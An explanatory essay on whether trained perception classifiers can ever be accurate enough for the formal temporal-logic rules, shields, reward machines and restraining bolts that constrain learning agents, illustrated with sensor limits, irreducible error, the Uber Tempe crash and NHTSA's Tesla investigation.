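# Imperfect perception and formal guarantees: can an AI system's classifiers ever be good enough for the rules that rely on them?

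## How formal rules on an agent get their facts about the world

A formal rule for an AI agent, which engineers call a specification, is an exact statement of which behaviours are acceptable, usually written in a logical language. With a mathematical model of the agent and its surroundings, one can sometimes prove that the agent will never break the rule. Chip designers and programmers have used this method for decades. More recently, computer scientists have applied it to agents that use reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward.

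Formal rules refer to facts, such as whether a pedestrian is in the crossing, the light is red, or a guest is under age. Proofs about the rules take these facts as given. A deployed agent has to get them from cameras, radar and trained classifiers (programs that have learned from examples to sort sensor readings into categories), and classifiers make mistakes. Whether classifiers can ever be good enough for the rules depends first on where the facts enter the system and what the proofs assume about them.

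### A rule about a crossing

Take a delivery vehicle that drives itself through a town under one rule: it must never enter a crossing while a pedestrian is in it. The rule has two building blocks. Let *ped* be true whenever at least one pedestrian is in the crossing ahead, and let *enter* be true at the moment the vehicle passes the line into the crossing. Statements like these, true or false at a given moment, are propositions. The rule is then

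G ¬(*enter* ∧ *ped*)

or in words, always not (vehicle enters and pedestrian present). The G stands for "globally".

The language is linear temporal logic, which dates from a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. It adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not": X means "at the next step", F means "eventually", U means "until", and G means "at every step". In an example from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the formula *r* ∨ X*g* holds at a step if *r* is true at that step or *g* is true one step later, and G(*r* ∨ X*g*) requires this at every step. A formula is true or false of a trace, which is the sequence of sets of propositions that hold at successive steps. The trace {}, {*ped*}, {*ped*}, {}, {*enter*} describes a vehicle that waits for someone to cross and then drives on, and it satisfies the rule. It would violate the rule if the last set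 were {*enter*, *ped*}.

In theory, those sets come from a labelling function, which maps the true state of the world to the propositions that hold in it. Given the complete state of the street, it returns *ped* exactly when someone is in the crossing. A real vehicle instead has a perception module, the sensors and trained classifiers that estimate which propositions hold. Its output for a proposition is called a label. A wrong label is either a false negative, which misses a pedestrian who is there, or a false positive, which reports one who is not. A perfect classifier is a perception module whose labels match the labelling function in every situation the agent can meet.

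The research literature often treats the mapping and the estimate as the same thing. *LTL2Action* (2021) suggests thinking of the labelling function as a collection of event detectors that fire when the propositions hold, which would make them perfect classifiers. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) starts from a known labelling function and describes indicators such as "the light is on" as readily available from simulators and real-world perception systems. That is plainly true of simulators, where the program can look up its own variable. Getting the indicators from a camera is a classification problem, and *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) treats it as one, with a class for each proposition or, where several can hold at once, a class for each combination. Ten propositions give 1,024 combinations.

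### From formula to automaton

A computer cannot easily check a formula against an endless future, so the standard approach is to turn the formula into an automaton that reads one set of propositions per step. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes this translation for LTLf, the variant of the logic for finite traces. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, a starting state, a table that gives the next state for each state and input, and a set of final states that mark success. A similar translation works for safety specifications in the original logic, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps.

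The bare crossing rule needs only two states, "unbroken" and "broken". The input {*enter*, *ped*} leads from the one to the other, and nothing leads back. A slightly stricter rule shows why automata need memory. Suppose the vehicle must also hold back for two further steps after a pedestrian has been in the crossing:

G (*ped* → (¬*enter* ∧ X¬*enter* ∧ XX¬*enter*))

Four states are enough for this one:

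| Current state | {} | {*ped*} | {*enter*} | {*enter*, *ped*} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to enter | Free to enter | Two steps to wait | Free to enter | Broken |
| Two steps to wait | One step to wait | Two steps to wait | Broken | Broken |
| One step to wait | Free to enter | Two steps to wait | Broken | Broken |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

On the inputs {}, {*ped*}, {}, {}, {*enter*}, the automaton goes from "free" to "two steps", then to "one step" and back to "free", so the vehicle may enter. A program that runs such a table step by step is called a monitor.

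The table takes only a set of propositions as input, with no column for an image, a radar echo or a degree of confidence. It works the same way whether those propositions came from the true state of the street or from a faulty detector. *Time to Reason* (2026) gives the example of a factory rule that packaging must not start until inspection is complete. When a sequence breaks this rule, the logic correctly returns a verdict of non-compliance if perception identifies the steps correctly, but returns a verdict of compliance if perception gets them wrong. That mistake leads to a correction during training because each training sequence comes with the right answer, but a vehicle on the road has no such answer to compare against.

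### Blocking actions and paying for them

The most direct use of the automaton is in a shield, a monitor that also blocks or replaces actions that would break the specification. Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield from two automata. One tracks the rule, and the other is a coarse model of the surroundings that fixes which observations can follow which actions. Together they define a game in which, at each turn, the environment picks an observation and the agent then picks an action. The agent loses if the rule's automaton ever reaches its broken state. A standard algorithm computes the winning region, the set of positions from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the game inside this region. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions in advance, or let the agent choose and replace any action that isn't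 permitted.

Solving the game produces a shield that accounts for later steps. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres, takes in up to 2 litres a second, and has a valve that must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The resulting shield blocks the valve from opening once the level is above 93 litres. A shield for the delivery vehicle would have to account for braking distance in the same way. A vehicle moving at speed cannot obey the crossing rule if it only starts braking at the line, so the shield needs the label for *ped* while the crossing is still some distance away.

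Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the sequence (f(s₀), a₀), (f(s₁), a₁) and so on always satisfies the specification, as long as the model of the environment is right. Here each s is a true state of the environment, each a is an action, and f is an "observer function" from states to labels. If an observation falls outside the model, the shield counts as having won the game, because it only has to work in environments that fit the model. Since f takes the true state as its argument, the mathematics cannot represent an observation that misreports the state.

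In a later survey, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) write that a shield can keep an agent out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. In one of their demonstrations, a drone delivers packages on a grid while a second drone, which the shield's model treats as a deliberate attacker, moves about. The shielded learner never broke the safety rule, even during training. This is good evidence that the game-solving works, but it doesn't test perception, because the shield had the exact state of the grid. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that assuming full knowledge of the state may be unrealistic. Researchers have also computed shields for environments that the agent can only partly observe, but the underlying planning problems there are hard or even undecidable.

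A reward machine is an automaton that reads labels and rewards a learning agent for completing the steps of a task. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example, in which an agent in a grid of offices has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state that means "no coffee yet", moves to a second state when the agent reaches the coffee machine, and gives a reward of 1 when the agent then reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward. The machine's state serves as memory, because the reward for reaching the office depends on whether the agent has already picked up the coffee, and the agent's position alone doesn't show that. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) traces one successful run of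 a simpler version, with the labels {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. The machine stays in its first state for one step, moves to the second on {coffee}, waits there, and reaches its accepting state on {office}.

A reward machine does not prevent bad actions. A machine for the delivery vehicle could give rewards for delivering parcels and stop giving them once *enter* and *ped* have occurred together, which would give the vehicle an incentive to learn to wait. But the machine bases rewards on labels, so if the classifier misses a pedestrian, the vehicle can receive the full reward for a run that broke the rule.

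### The restraining bolt

Descriptions of shields and reward machines are usually vague about who supplies the labels. The restraining bolt is more explicit. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) takes the name from the device that droid owners in Star Wars attach to their droids to limit what they do. In the paper, a learning agent pursues its own task while a separate authority imposes rules on it, and those rules concern features of the world that the agent cannot observe.

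They define a feature as a function from W, the set of real states of the world, to a set of values, such as numbers or true and false. One group of features makes up what the agent observes. A second group, which they assume is disjoint from the first, gives the truth values of the propositions in the bolt's rules, so it is equivalent to a labelling function. Because each feature is a function of the real state, its value is correct by definition, and the formalism has no separate symbol for an estimate of a feature.

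When the agent acts, the world moves to a new state. The agent receives its own features of that state and the bolt receives the others. The bolt then advances an automaton for each LTLf rule (in the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula). It sends the agent the current state of each automaton and a reward whenever a rule is satisfied, so the agent learns how far along each rule is but not the underlying facts.

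The main theorem reduces learning under a bolt to ordinary reinforcement learning in which the agent's state consists of its own features plus the states of the automata. An optimal policy for the enlarged problem is optimal for the original one. The proof depends on dropping the hidden features from the equation for the value of a state. De Giacomo and colleagues justify this by noting that the automaton's next state follows from its current state and the new features. The step also seems to require that the old hidden features do not help predict the new ones, but they often do. For example, a guest who is a minor now will still be a minor one step later.

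Their party robot knows where the drinks, the snacks and the people are, and it earns a reward for each delivery. It has no sophisticated way to perceive people and does not remember who has received what. The bolt's rule is to serve every person exactly one drink and one snack, and never to serve alcohol to a minor. In a simulation with two guests, the robot took about a minute to settle on a policy that satisfied the rule. The guests sat in known, fixed places, so each seat could identify a guest, and the robot could learn which seat gets no beer without using anyone's age.

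The bolt needs the identity and age of each guest and a record of what they have had. In the simulator, each age is an entry in a program. For a real party, De Giacomo and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a commercial face-analysis service from Microsoft could supply the information. The proof is about true ages, but such a service would supply estimates. How well it can tell a seventeen-year-old from a nineteen-year-old depends on faces and training data, and the theorem has no bearing on that.

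Even with true ages, the bolt comes with a weaker guarantee than a shield. De Giacomo and colleagues say they do not guarantee hard satisfaction of the rules, even after training, partly because an authority may write a rule that the agent cannot obey. They guarantee only that the agent can learn whatever policy earns the most combined reward. They also write that, given enough training, the learned policy will in general satisfy the rules when it runs in the real world. But the agent trains in a simulator, where the bolt gets its input from virtual sensors, so this claim is only as reliable as the match between those sensors and the physical ones that replace them in the real world.

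### The form of the guarantee

The assumption of perfect labels is widespread. Parac and colleagues, writing in October 2026, report that most methods for learning reward machines still assume an oracle that detects every event perfectly. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) describes much of the work on temporal logic in reinforcement learning as resting on observable propositions, and cites six papers that take the observation to be perfect against three that allow some noise. There are exceptions, then, among them Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, who start from a traffic light seen through a slush-covered lens. Still, a typical guarantee of obedience has this shape:

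*If the labels equal the truth at every step, and if the model of the surroundings is right, then every run satisfies the rule.*

The guarantee combines a mathematical result with an empirical premise. The result is that the trace of labels satisfies the rule as long as the labels follow one another in ways the model allows. The premise is that the trace of labels is the same as the trace of the world. This is a claim about a particular camera, a particular classifier and the streets of a particular town, and it covers every step of every run.

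The theorem does not cover a run with even one wrong label. Such a run may still obey the rule, since a falsely detected pedestrian only makes the vehicle wait, and a missed one does no harm while the vehicle is parked. But a perception module that is right 99.9% of the time does not satisfy the theorem's premise, so the theorem provides no guarantee, not even a slightly weaker one. Any assurance about the vehicle has to come from a different theorem that accounts for the error rate. The same problem applies to *enter*, because the mathematics treats the agent's own actions as known exactly, whereas a real vehicle has to estimate where the line is.

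### Labels, world and intention

"The vehicle obeys its rule" can mean that the rule is satisfied according to its classifiers' labels, that the rule is satisfied in the world, or that the rule captures what people wanted. Computer scientists were already distinguishing these meanings in the 1980s and 1990s.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance, where entries must never exceed payments. The controlling computer can detect a coin or a push on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect an entry. To turn the requirement into a program, Jackson and Zave need facts about the turnstile that hold whatever the program does: each push leads to one entry before the next push can happen, and nobody can push a locked barrier. They insist that anyone who uses such facts must write them down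 explicitly, and they note that observation could prove the descriptions false. A visitor who climbs over the turnstile violates the requirement even though the program runs exactly as designed. Detecting a coin also requires a judgement, because they define the event as the insertion of a *valid* coin, so something has to distinguish coins from slugs.

On this scheme, the program also relies on the assumption that the label *ped* appears exactly when a pedestrian is in the crossing. This is much less certain than an assumption about a mechanical lock. The vehicle's log can show that *enter* and *ped* never occurred together, but it can't establish that the vehicle never entered while a pedestrian was in the crossing until someone has checked the perception module separately.

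*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Smith argues that a proof of correctness would not have helped, because such proofs relate a program to a model of the world, and the designers' model did not include the moon. Smith wrote that "we have no theory" of the relation between the model and the world. That is less true now, because engineers routinely measure a classifier's mistakes against images that people have labelled by hand. This quantifies the relation, though only for one proposition and one set of images.

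Smith also asks whose intention a correct program is supposed to match. The public wants peace, while a technician several levels down writes code to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The crossing rule has the same problem on a smaller scale. As written, it lets a vehicle already inside the crossing keep rolling when somebody steps out in front of it, because *enter* is true only at the line. It also lets the vehicle pass at full speed beside a child with one foot on the kerb. Both faults are in the wording of the rule, so better perception would not fix them. Rewording the rule, in turn, would not help the classifier find a pedestrian it has missed.

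The rule's wording and the classifier are connected in one way. A label can be called wrong only after someone has decided what the rule's words cover, such as whether a person wheeling a bicycle is a pedestrian and exactly where the crossing begins. The theorems take the labelling function as given, but for a word like "pedestrian" nobody has a formula for that function. In practice, the closest substitute is a set of pictures that people have labelled.

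## What sensors miss: occlusion, distance, weather and noise

A set of labelled pictures can test a classifier only on things that somebody could see in them. Some pedestrians are lost before any classifier runs, because they never appear in the picture or appear too small or faint to identify.

Self-driving vehicles mostly use three kinds of sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews how each one works and fails. A camera focuses light onto a grid of pixels, and a processor turns the raw values into an image. The image gives the most detail about what an object is, but only indirect evidence of its distance. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives accurate distances in three dimensions. Radar uses radio waves, usually at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and also measures an object's speed. It works in the dark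 and performs well in bad weather, but its picture of the scene is much coarser.

### Hidden and distant pedestrians

Occlusion occurs when one object hides another from a sensor. A parked van blocks visible light, laser pulses and most of the signal a radar would need. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a camera-based detector missed 3% of the visible pedestrians and 27% of the largely hidden ones on KITTI, a standard collection of street scenes recorded from a car. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), hiding any single body joint significantly raised the miss rate. A typical case was a person standing behind a vehicle with only the head and upper body showing.

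Even the 27% leaves out the worst cases. People label these collections by looking at the recordings, so a completely hidden pedestrian usually has no label, and missing them doesn't lower a detector's score. Common scoring rules exclude even more people. *Strip-Fusion* (2026), which combines ordinary and thermal cameras, describes the usual "Reasonable" setting as counting only pedestrians who are more than 55 pixels tall and at most partly hidden.

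The 55 pixels matter because an object's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. With a camera whose focal length is equivalent to 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall appears shorter than 55 pixels beyond about 31 metres, and a child of 1.1 metres does so beyond 20 metres. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 31 metres in a little over two seconds. Lidar beams also spread apart with distance. Beams separated by 0.2 degrees are 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so only one or two columns of beams may hit a person.

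Distance also makes it harder to locate an object. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, lists four types of sensing error. The system can miss an object, report one that isn't there (a "ghost"), get an object's position or speed wrong, or misread its meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light.

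Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate position error with a car driving at 30 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the stopped vehicle is in the same lane and there is no room to change lanes, the car must start braking at once, at 3 m/s² or more. If the vehicle is at the side of the road, hard braking is unnecessary. The two positions are 5 metres apart, which is under 3.5% of the distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider an accuracy of 10 centimetres at that range unrealistic for reasonably priced sensors, but an error of 10%, or 15 metres, achievable. They therefore propose measuring sideways position relative to the lane, because the braking decision depends on it.

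The crossing rule has the same difficulty, because *ped* is either true or false and a small error in position can flip it. If the perception module detects a pedestrian but places them a metre too far to the left, on the pavement, the label for *ped* is a false negative.

### Darkness, weather, blur and delay

A camera in the dark collects little light, so random noise makes up more of each pixel's value. Glare can push a pixel to its maximum value, where it records the same number whatever is in front of it. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Mean average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms, fell by up to 62.9% at night relative to clear daytime. The least robust detector kept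 about 69% of its clear-weather score on average across the four conditions.

Mahin and colleagues attribute these drops solely to the change in environment, which seems too strong. The clear and bad-weather images come from two different collections, recorded with different cameras in different countries. The detectors' training also included no night scenes. Some of the 62.9% must be due to light that never reached the sensor, and some to unfamiliar images that a better-trained detector could handle, but the experiment can't separate the two.

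For *MobileOcc* (2025), a dataset for mobile robots, researchers did a smaller check, reviewing 300 frames by hand. At night the detector found a smaller share of the people present, but its detections remained mostly correct. Darkness therefore caused more missed people than false detections, and missing people is the more dangerous error for the crossing rule.

Fog, rain and snow affect lidar because droplets and flakes scatter the pulses. Some pulses never reach the object, and others bounce back early and register as something that isn't there. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) describes these effects but also reports that lidar detection can improve in heavier snowfall. In its results, the complexity of the objects affected detection more than the severity of the weather did. Comparisons between snowy and clear scenes can therefore mislead if the scenes contain different objects.

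Radar can produce ghosts when a radio wave bounces off a wall on its way back, making the sensor place the object where it isn't. Water and dust on the sensor's surface also weaken the signal. Possenti and colleagues describe research on radar faults as comparatively limited, so it is hard to give a figure to compare with those for cameras. Dirt affects the other sensors too, and a muddy patch on a lens hides everything in one direction until somebody cleans it.

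Motion blur occurs because a camera gathers light over a short interval. If the vehicle is turning at 30 degrees a second and the exposure lasts 20 milliseconds, the view rotates by 0.6 degrees, which smears the image by about 10 pixels in the camera described above. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 30 metres away is only about 17 pixels across. Longer exposures at night make the smear worse.

Delay can leave a sharp reading out of date. If a label takes 100 milliseconds to arrive, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h has moved 1.4 metres, and a person on the kerb may have stepped into the crossing. Sensors whose timing differs slightly can also report one object in two places.

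### Why a better classifier cannot help

Engineers can reduce many of these errors with more training data or a larger model. A simple argument shows that some will remain. Let s be the true state of the world and h(s) the reading that the sensors produce in that state. A classifier g sees only the reading, so its label is g(h(s)). If two states s₁ and s₂ produce the same reading, then

h(s₁) = h(s₂), and therefore g(h(s₁)) = g(h(s₂)).

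If two states s₁ and s₂ produce the same sensor reading, a classifier g that sees only the reading must give them the same label. If someone is in the crossing in s₁ and nobody is in s₂, one of the two labels must be wrong. This is true for any g, including a network of any size with any amount of training. A perfect classifier can exist only if the reading always determines whether the proposition is true.

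Irreducible error is the error rate that no classifier can beat, given what the sensor records. For each possible reading o, the best a classifier can do is to choose the more probable answer, and it is then wrong as often as the less probable answer is true. Averaging over all readings gives

E* = Σ P(o) · min{P(*ped* | o), 1 − P(*ped* | o)}

Statisticians call this the Bayes error.

Suppose a parked van hides one end of the crossing and the rest is empty. In 1% of the cases where the vehicle gets exactly this view, or 100 out of 10,000 approaches, a child is standing in the hidden part. If the classifier always answers "no child", it is right 99% of the time but misses all 100 children. If it always answers "child", it misses none but is wrong on the other 9,900 approaches. Guessing at random doesn't help. A classifier that answers "child" on a random tenth of the approaches catches about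 10 of the 100 children and raises about 990 false alarms.

The lowest possible error rate for this view is thus 1%, and the classifier that achieves it never finds a hidden child. If missing a child is more than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, it is better to answer "child", despite the far higher error rate. Changing the answer changes which mistakes the vehicle makes, but it adds no information to the view. The vehicle can allow for this uncertainty by driving cautiously near hidden areas, but that does not make the label more accurate.

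A classifier could also correctly report a 1% probability of a child. But the automaton needs a true or false label, so the system must still convert the 1% into one or the other. If it always answers "no child", the chance that all the labels are right over 100 independent approaches of this kind is about 37%, so the premise of perfect labels is more likely to fail than to hold.

The 1% depends on the street as well as the sensor. It would be higher outside a school at the end of the day and close to zero on an industrial estate at midnight. This variation makes irreducible error hard to measure. The error rate of the best existing classifier is an upper bound, provided that the test includes the people nobody could see. The 27% miss rate on KITTI is not an estimate of irreducible error, because those pedestrians were usually partly visible and a better detector might find many of them.

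### Fano's inequality

The van example relies on readings that are exactly the same. With a noisy sensor, two readings are almost never identical, and the pedestrian may shift the probabilities only slightly. Fano's inequality, a standard result from information theory, covers this case. Let X be the fact to be determined, with k possible values, let Y be the reading, and let e be the error rate of any method of guessing X from Y. Then

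H(X | Y) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(k − 1)

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains after seeing the reading, and h(e) = −e·log₂ e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e). For a proposition that is either true or false, k is 2 and the last term is zero, so the error rate e must be large enough that h(e) is at least H(X | Y).

In the van example, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.081 bits, and the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1%, the same as the direct calculation. If a better sensor removed half the uncertainty, the bound would fall to a little over 0.4%, and it would reach zero only if no uncertainty were left.

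The inequality gives a lower bound on the irreducible error without requiring a list of which states look alike or any knowledge of the classifier. It requires only an estimate of how much information the readings carry about the fact, but making that estimate takes a good model of the sensor and the street. The actual irreducible error may be higher than the bound.

### Limits on what a robot can achieve

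A vehicle has to act as well as label things, and a wrong label does not always lead to a wrong action. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, extend Fano's inequality from guesses to actions. They score a robot's performance between 0 and 1 and derive an upper bound on the score any policy can achieve with a given sensor.

For a single decision, the ceiling on the robot's average score depends on its blind score, which is the best average it could get with its sensors switched off, and on how much information the sensor reading carries about the state. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The ceiling is the largest score p for which the divergence between a coin with success rate p and a coin with success rate equal to the blind score does not exceed the information in the reading. For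 instance, if a blind robot succeeds half the time and its sensor supplies 0.14 bits, no policy can succeed more than about 72% of the time.

The blind score matters because some tasks hardly need a sensor. In one example, a robot on a short row of squares has to reach a goal without falling into lava. The moves left, right, right reach the goal from any starting square. With a sensor that returns pure noise, the calculated ceiling is 3.5 points over five steps, and this blind sequence earns 3.425. Likewise, a delivery vehicle that never enters any crossing obeys its rule without perception, but it delivers very little.

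In a second experiment, where sensing matters, a simulated robot has to choose one of ten paths past six randomly placed cylinders, using a noisy depth sensor that measures distances along rays. With 5 rays, no policy can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time (a bound that holds with 95% confidence). A neural network trained with 50 rays avoided collisions about 86% of the time. Better software for the 5-ray sensor therefore could not match the performance already achieved with 50 rays.

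Such results depend on a known model of the sensor, which is easy to supply for simulated rays but much harder for a camera in a town. The ceiling can also be too loose, because the method counts all the information a reading carries about the state, including details irrelevant to the task. A camera image contains so much irrelevant detail that the ceiling could easily be near 1, which would exclude almost nothing.

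*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) tightens the lower bound on cost for tasks that involve many steps. The earlier method estimates the sensor's information as if the robot were moving without feedback. But a good controller keeps the robot in a narrow range of states, so the sensor provides less new information. The new method uses this lower estimate to raise the bound, then uses the higher bound to improve the estimate, and repeats until the two are consistent. On a simple problem with a known answer, the new bound captured over 80% of the true minimum cost at moderate noise. On a simulated car-tracking task, it remained informative at every noise level, while a bound based on uncontrolled motion was uninformative.

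### More sensors, more viewpoints and memory

Real vehicles use more than one image to judge a crossing. They carry several sensors, they move, and they can store earlier readings. This extra information can lower the irreducible error or leave it unchanged, but it can never raise it. The argument still applies, because Majumdar and colleagues treat the outputs of all sensors as one combined reading and allow policies that use the whole history of readings. We can do the same for a label by letting o stand for everything the vehicle has recorded so far.

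How much extra information helps depends on its quality. Suppose a roadside camera also watches the area behind the van. Over the 10,000 approaches, it detects 90 of the 100 children and raises 10 false alarms. A classifier that relies on the camera makes 20 mistakes, and the error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%. If the camera instead raised 99 false alarms, any given alarm would be more likely false than true, so the lowest possible error rate would still be 1%. The alarms would nevertheless be very useful to a vehicle designed to stop for them.

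In experiments, adding a sensor to a trained system does not always help. *RAF* (2026) reports that lidar greatly improves systems that combine cameras and radar, even in bad weather, and raised the score of one of them from 41.5 to 66.4. But adding a camera to systems that already had lidar and radar sometimes made the results worse in bad weather. An ideal classifier would ignore a useless image, so this is a weakness of the trained systems and does not change the theoretical limit. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) tests a system that uses a camera and lidar by blocking one of them. The remaining sensor made up for some of the loss, but far from all of it when the lidar was completely blocked.

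The irreducible error stays above zero as long as the vehicle's complete record, including earlier images, could have been the same with or without a pedestrian in the crossing. A child who has been behind a van since before the vehicle turned into the street appears in no earlier image. Sensors mounted on the same roof share nearly the same blind area. Earlier images also become outdated. A child running at 3 metres per second can cover 9 metres in the three seconds since the sensors last recorded an empty pavement.

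The strongest form of the objection is that the vehicle is moving, so the view behind the van opens up as the vehicle approaches. The irreducible error may be practically zero right next to the crossing, but by then it may be too late to stop. A vehicle travelling at 30 km/h and braking at 5 m/s² needs about 7 metres to stop, even if it starts braking without any delay. The crossing rule therefore depends on the error at the last point where the vehicle can still stop before the line.

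### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's driver-assistance software, sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), relies on cameras alone; the company began dropping radar in mid-2021. The human driver remains responsible and must be ready to take over. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which TTNews describes as a possible basis for a recall. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

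NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's driving software failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed that, in similar conditions, there were further crashes in which the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

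The alleged defect concerns whether the cameras can currently see well enough, which is a different proposition from *ped*. The software has to judge this too, and without another sensor it must rely largely on the same degraded images. Tesla later began work on an update to this part of the system. By the company's own analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed at the time.

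Tesla has also stated that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss from glare. If the usual image processing discards detail that the pixels recorded, a classifier that works from the raw values has a lower irreducible error. But a pixel that glare has pushed to its maximum has no detail left to recover. NHTSA wrote in March that it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

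We can learn little about how often the software fails from nine crashes among millions of vehicles, especially as NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. The crashes also do not establish that radar would have prevented any of them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, seeks evidence on both points. It asks for monthly mileage, all materials related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. As of early December 2026, the investigation appeared to still be open, with no recall announced.

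## How trained classifiers err on things the sensors do capture

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away, and its lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The car was travelling at roughly 20 m/s, and braking at 5 m/s² would have stopped it in about 40 metres.

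The National Transportation Safety Board (2019), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's labels in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and driving along the next lane |
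| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

Each change of label made the next prediction worse, because the software predicted an object's path from its past positions but stopped using those positions whenever the label changed. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along a lane.

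The software never applied the label "pedestrian", and the board found that its design made no allowance for people who cross away from a marked crossing. When the software finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before the impact. The human operator was looking at a phone. The board gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

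Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through revised software and told the board that the new version would have recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The sensors had therefore recorded enough for software to recognise the pedestrian. But Uber was testing the software on the scene its engineers had most reason to get right, so the result is weak evidence that it would recognise other unusual pedestrians.

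### Noise and novelty

The child behind the parked van, present on 1% of approaches, is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or missing information in a familiar situation. More data on that view makes the 1% estimate more precise but does not reveal whether a child is there this time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of experience. Someone in an inflatable dinosaur costume may be in full view, but if the training images contained nothing similar, there is no record from which to calculate a percentage. Collecting the right data can remove this uncertainty.

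A standard classifier's output does not distinguish the two. The classifier computes a score z for each category on its list and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

These always add up to 1 over the listed categories, so the classifier has to treat the dinosaur as some mixture of pedestrian, vehicle, bicycle and so on. It can also give almost all the probability to one category. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data*, studied networks built from a common unit that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and is linear within each one. Far enough out in a given direction, the input stays within one region, where the gap between the top two scores normally grows in proportion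 to distance. A gap of 10 makes the top category over 20,000 times as probable as the next, and confidence approaches 100% as the gap widens. Pixel values have a maximum, so a real image can only be so far out, but the result still means that low confidence is not a dependable sign of novelty.

The usual remedy is a separate novelty detector. It takes the classifier's representation of an image, a list of numbers φ(x), and flags the image if training images rarely produced similar numbers. This works only if new things get different numbers from familiar ones. If φ keeps only an object's height and width, a wheelchair user and a large dustbin might get the same numbers, and no calculation on those numbers could then separate them. The argument is the same as for identical sensor readings, except that here the camera recorded the difference and the network discarded it. A richer representation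 would help, but nobody can list in advance every difference it will need to keep, which is why the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich concludes that safety in an open world cannot be proved.

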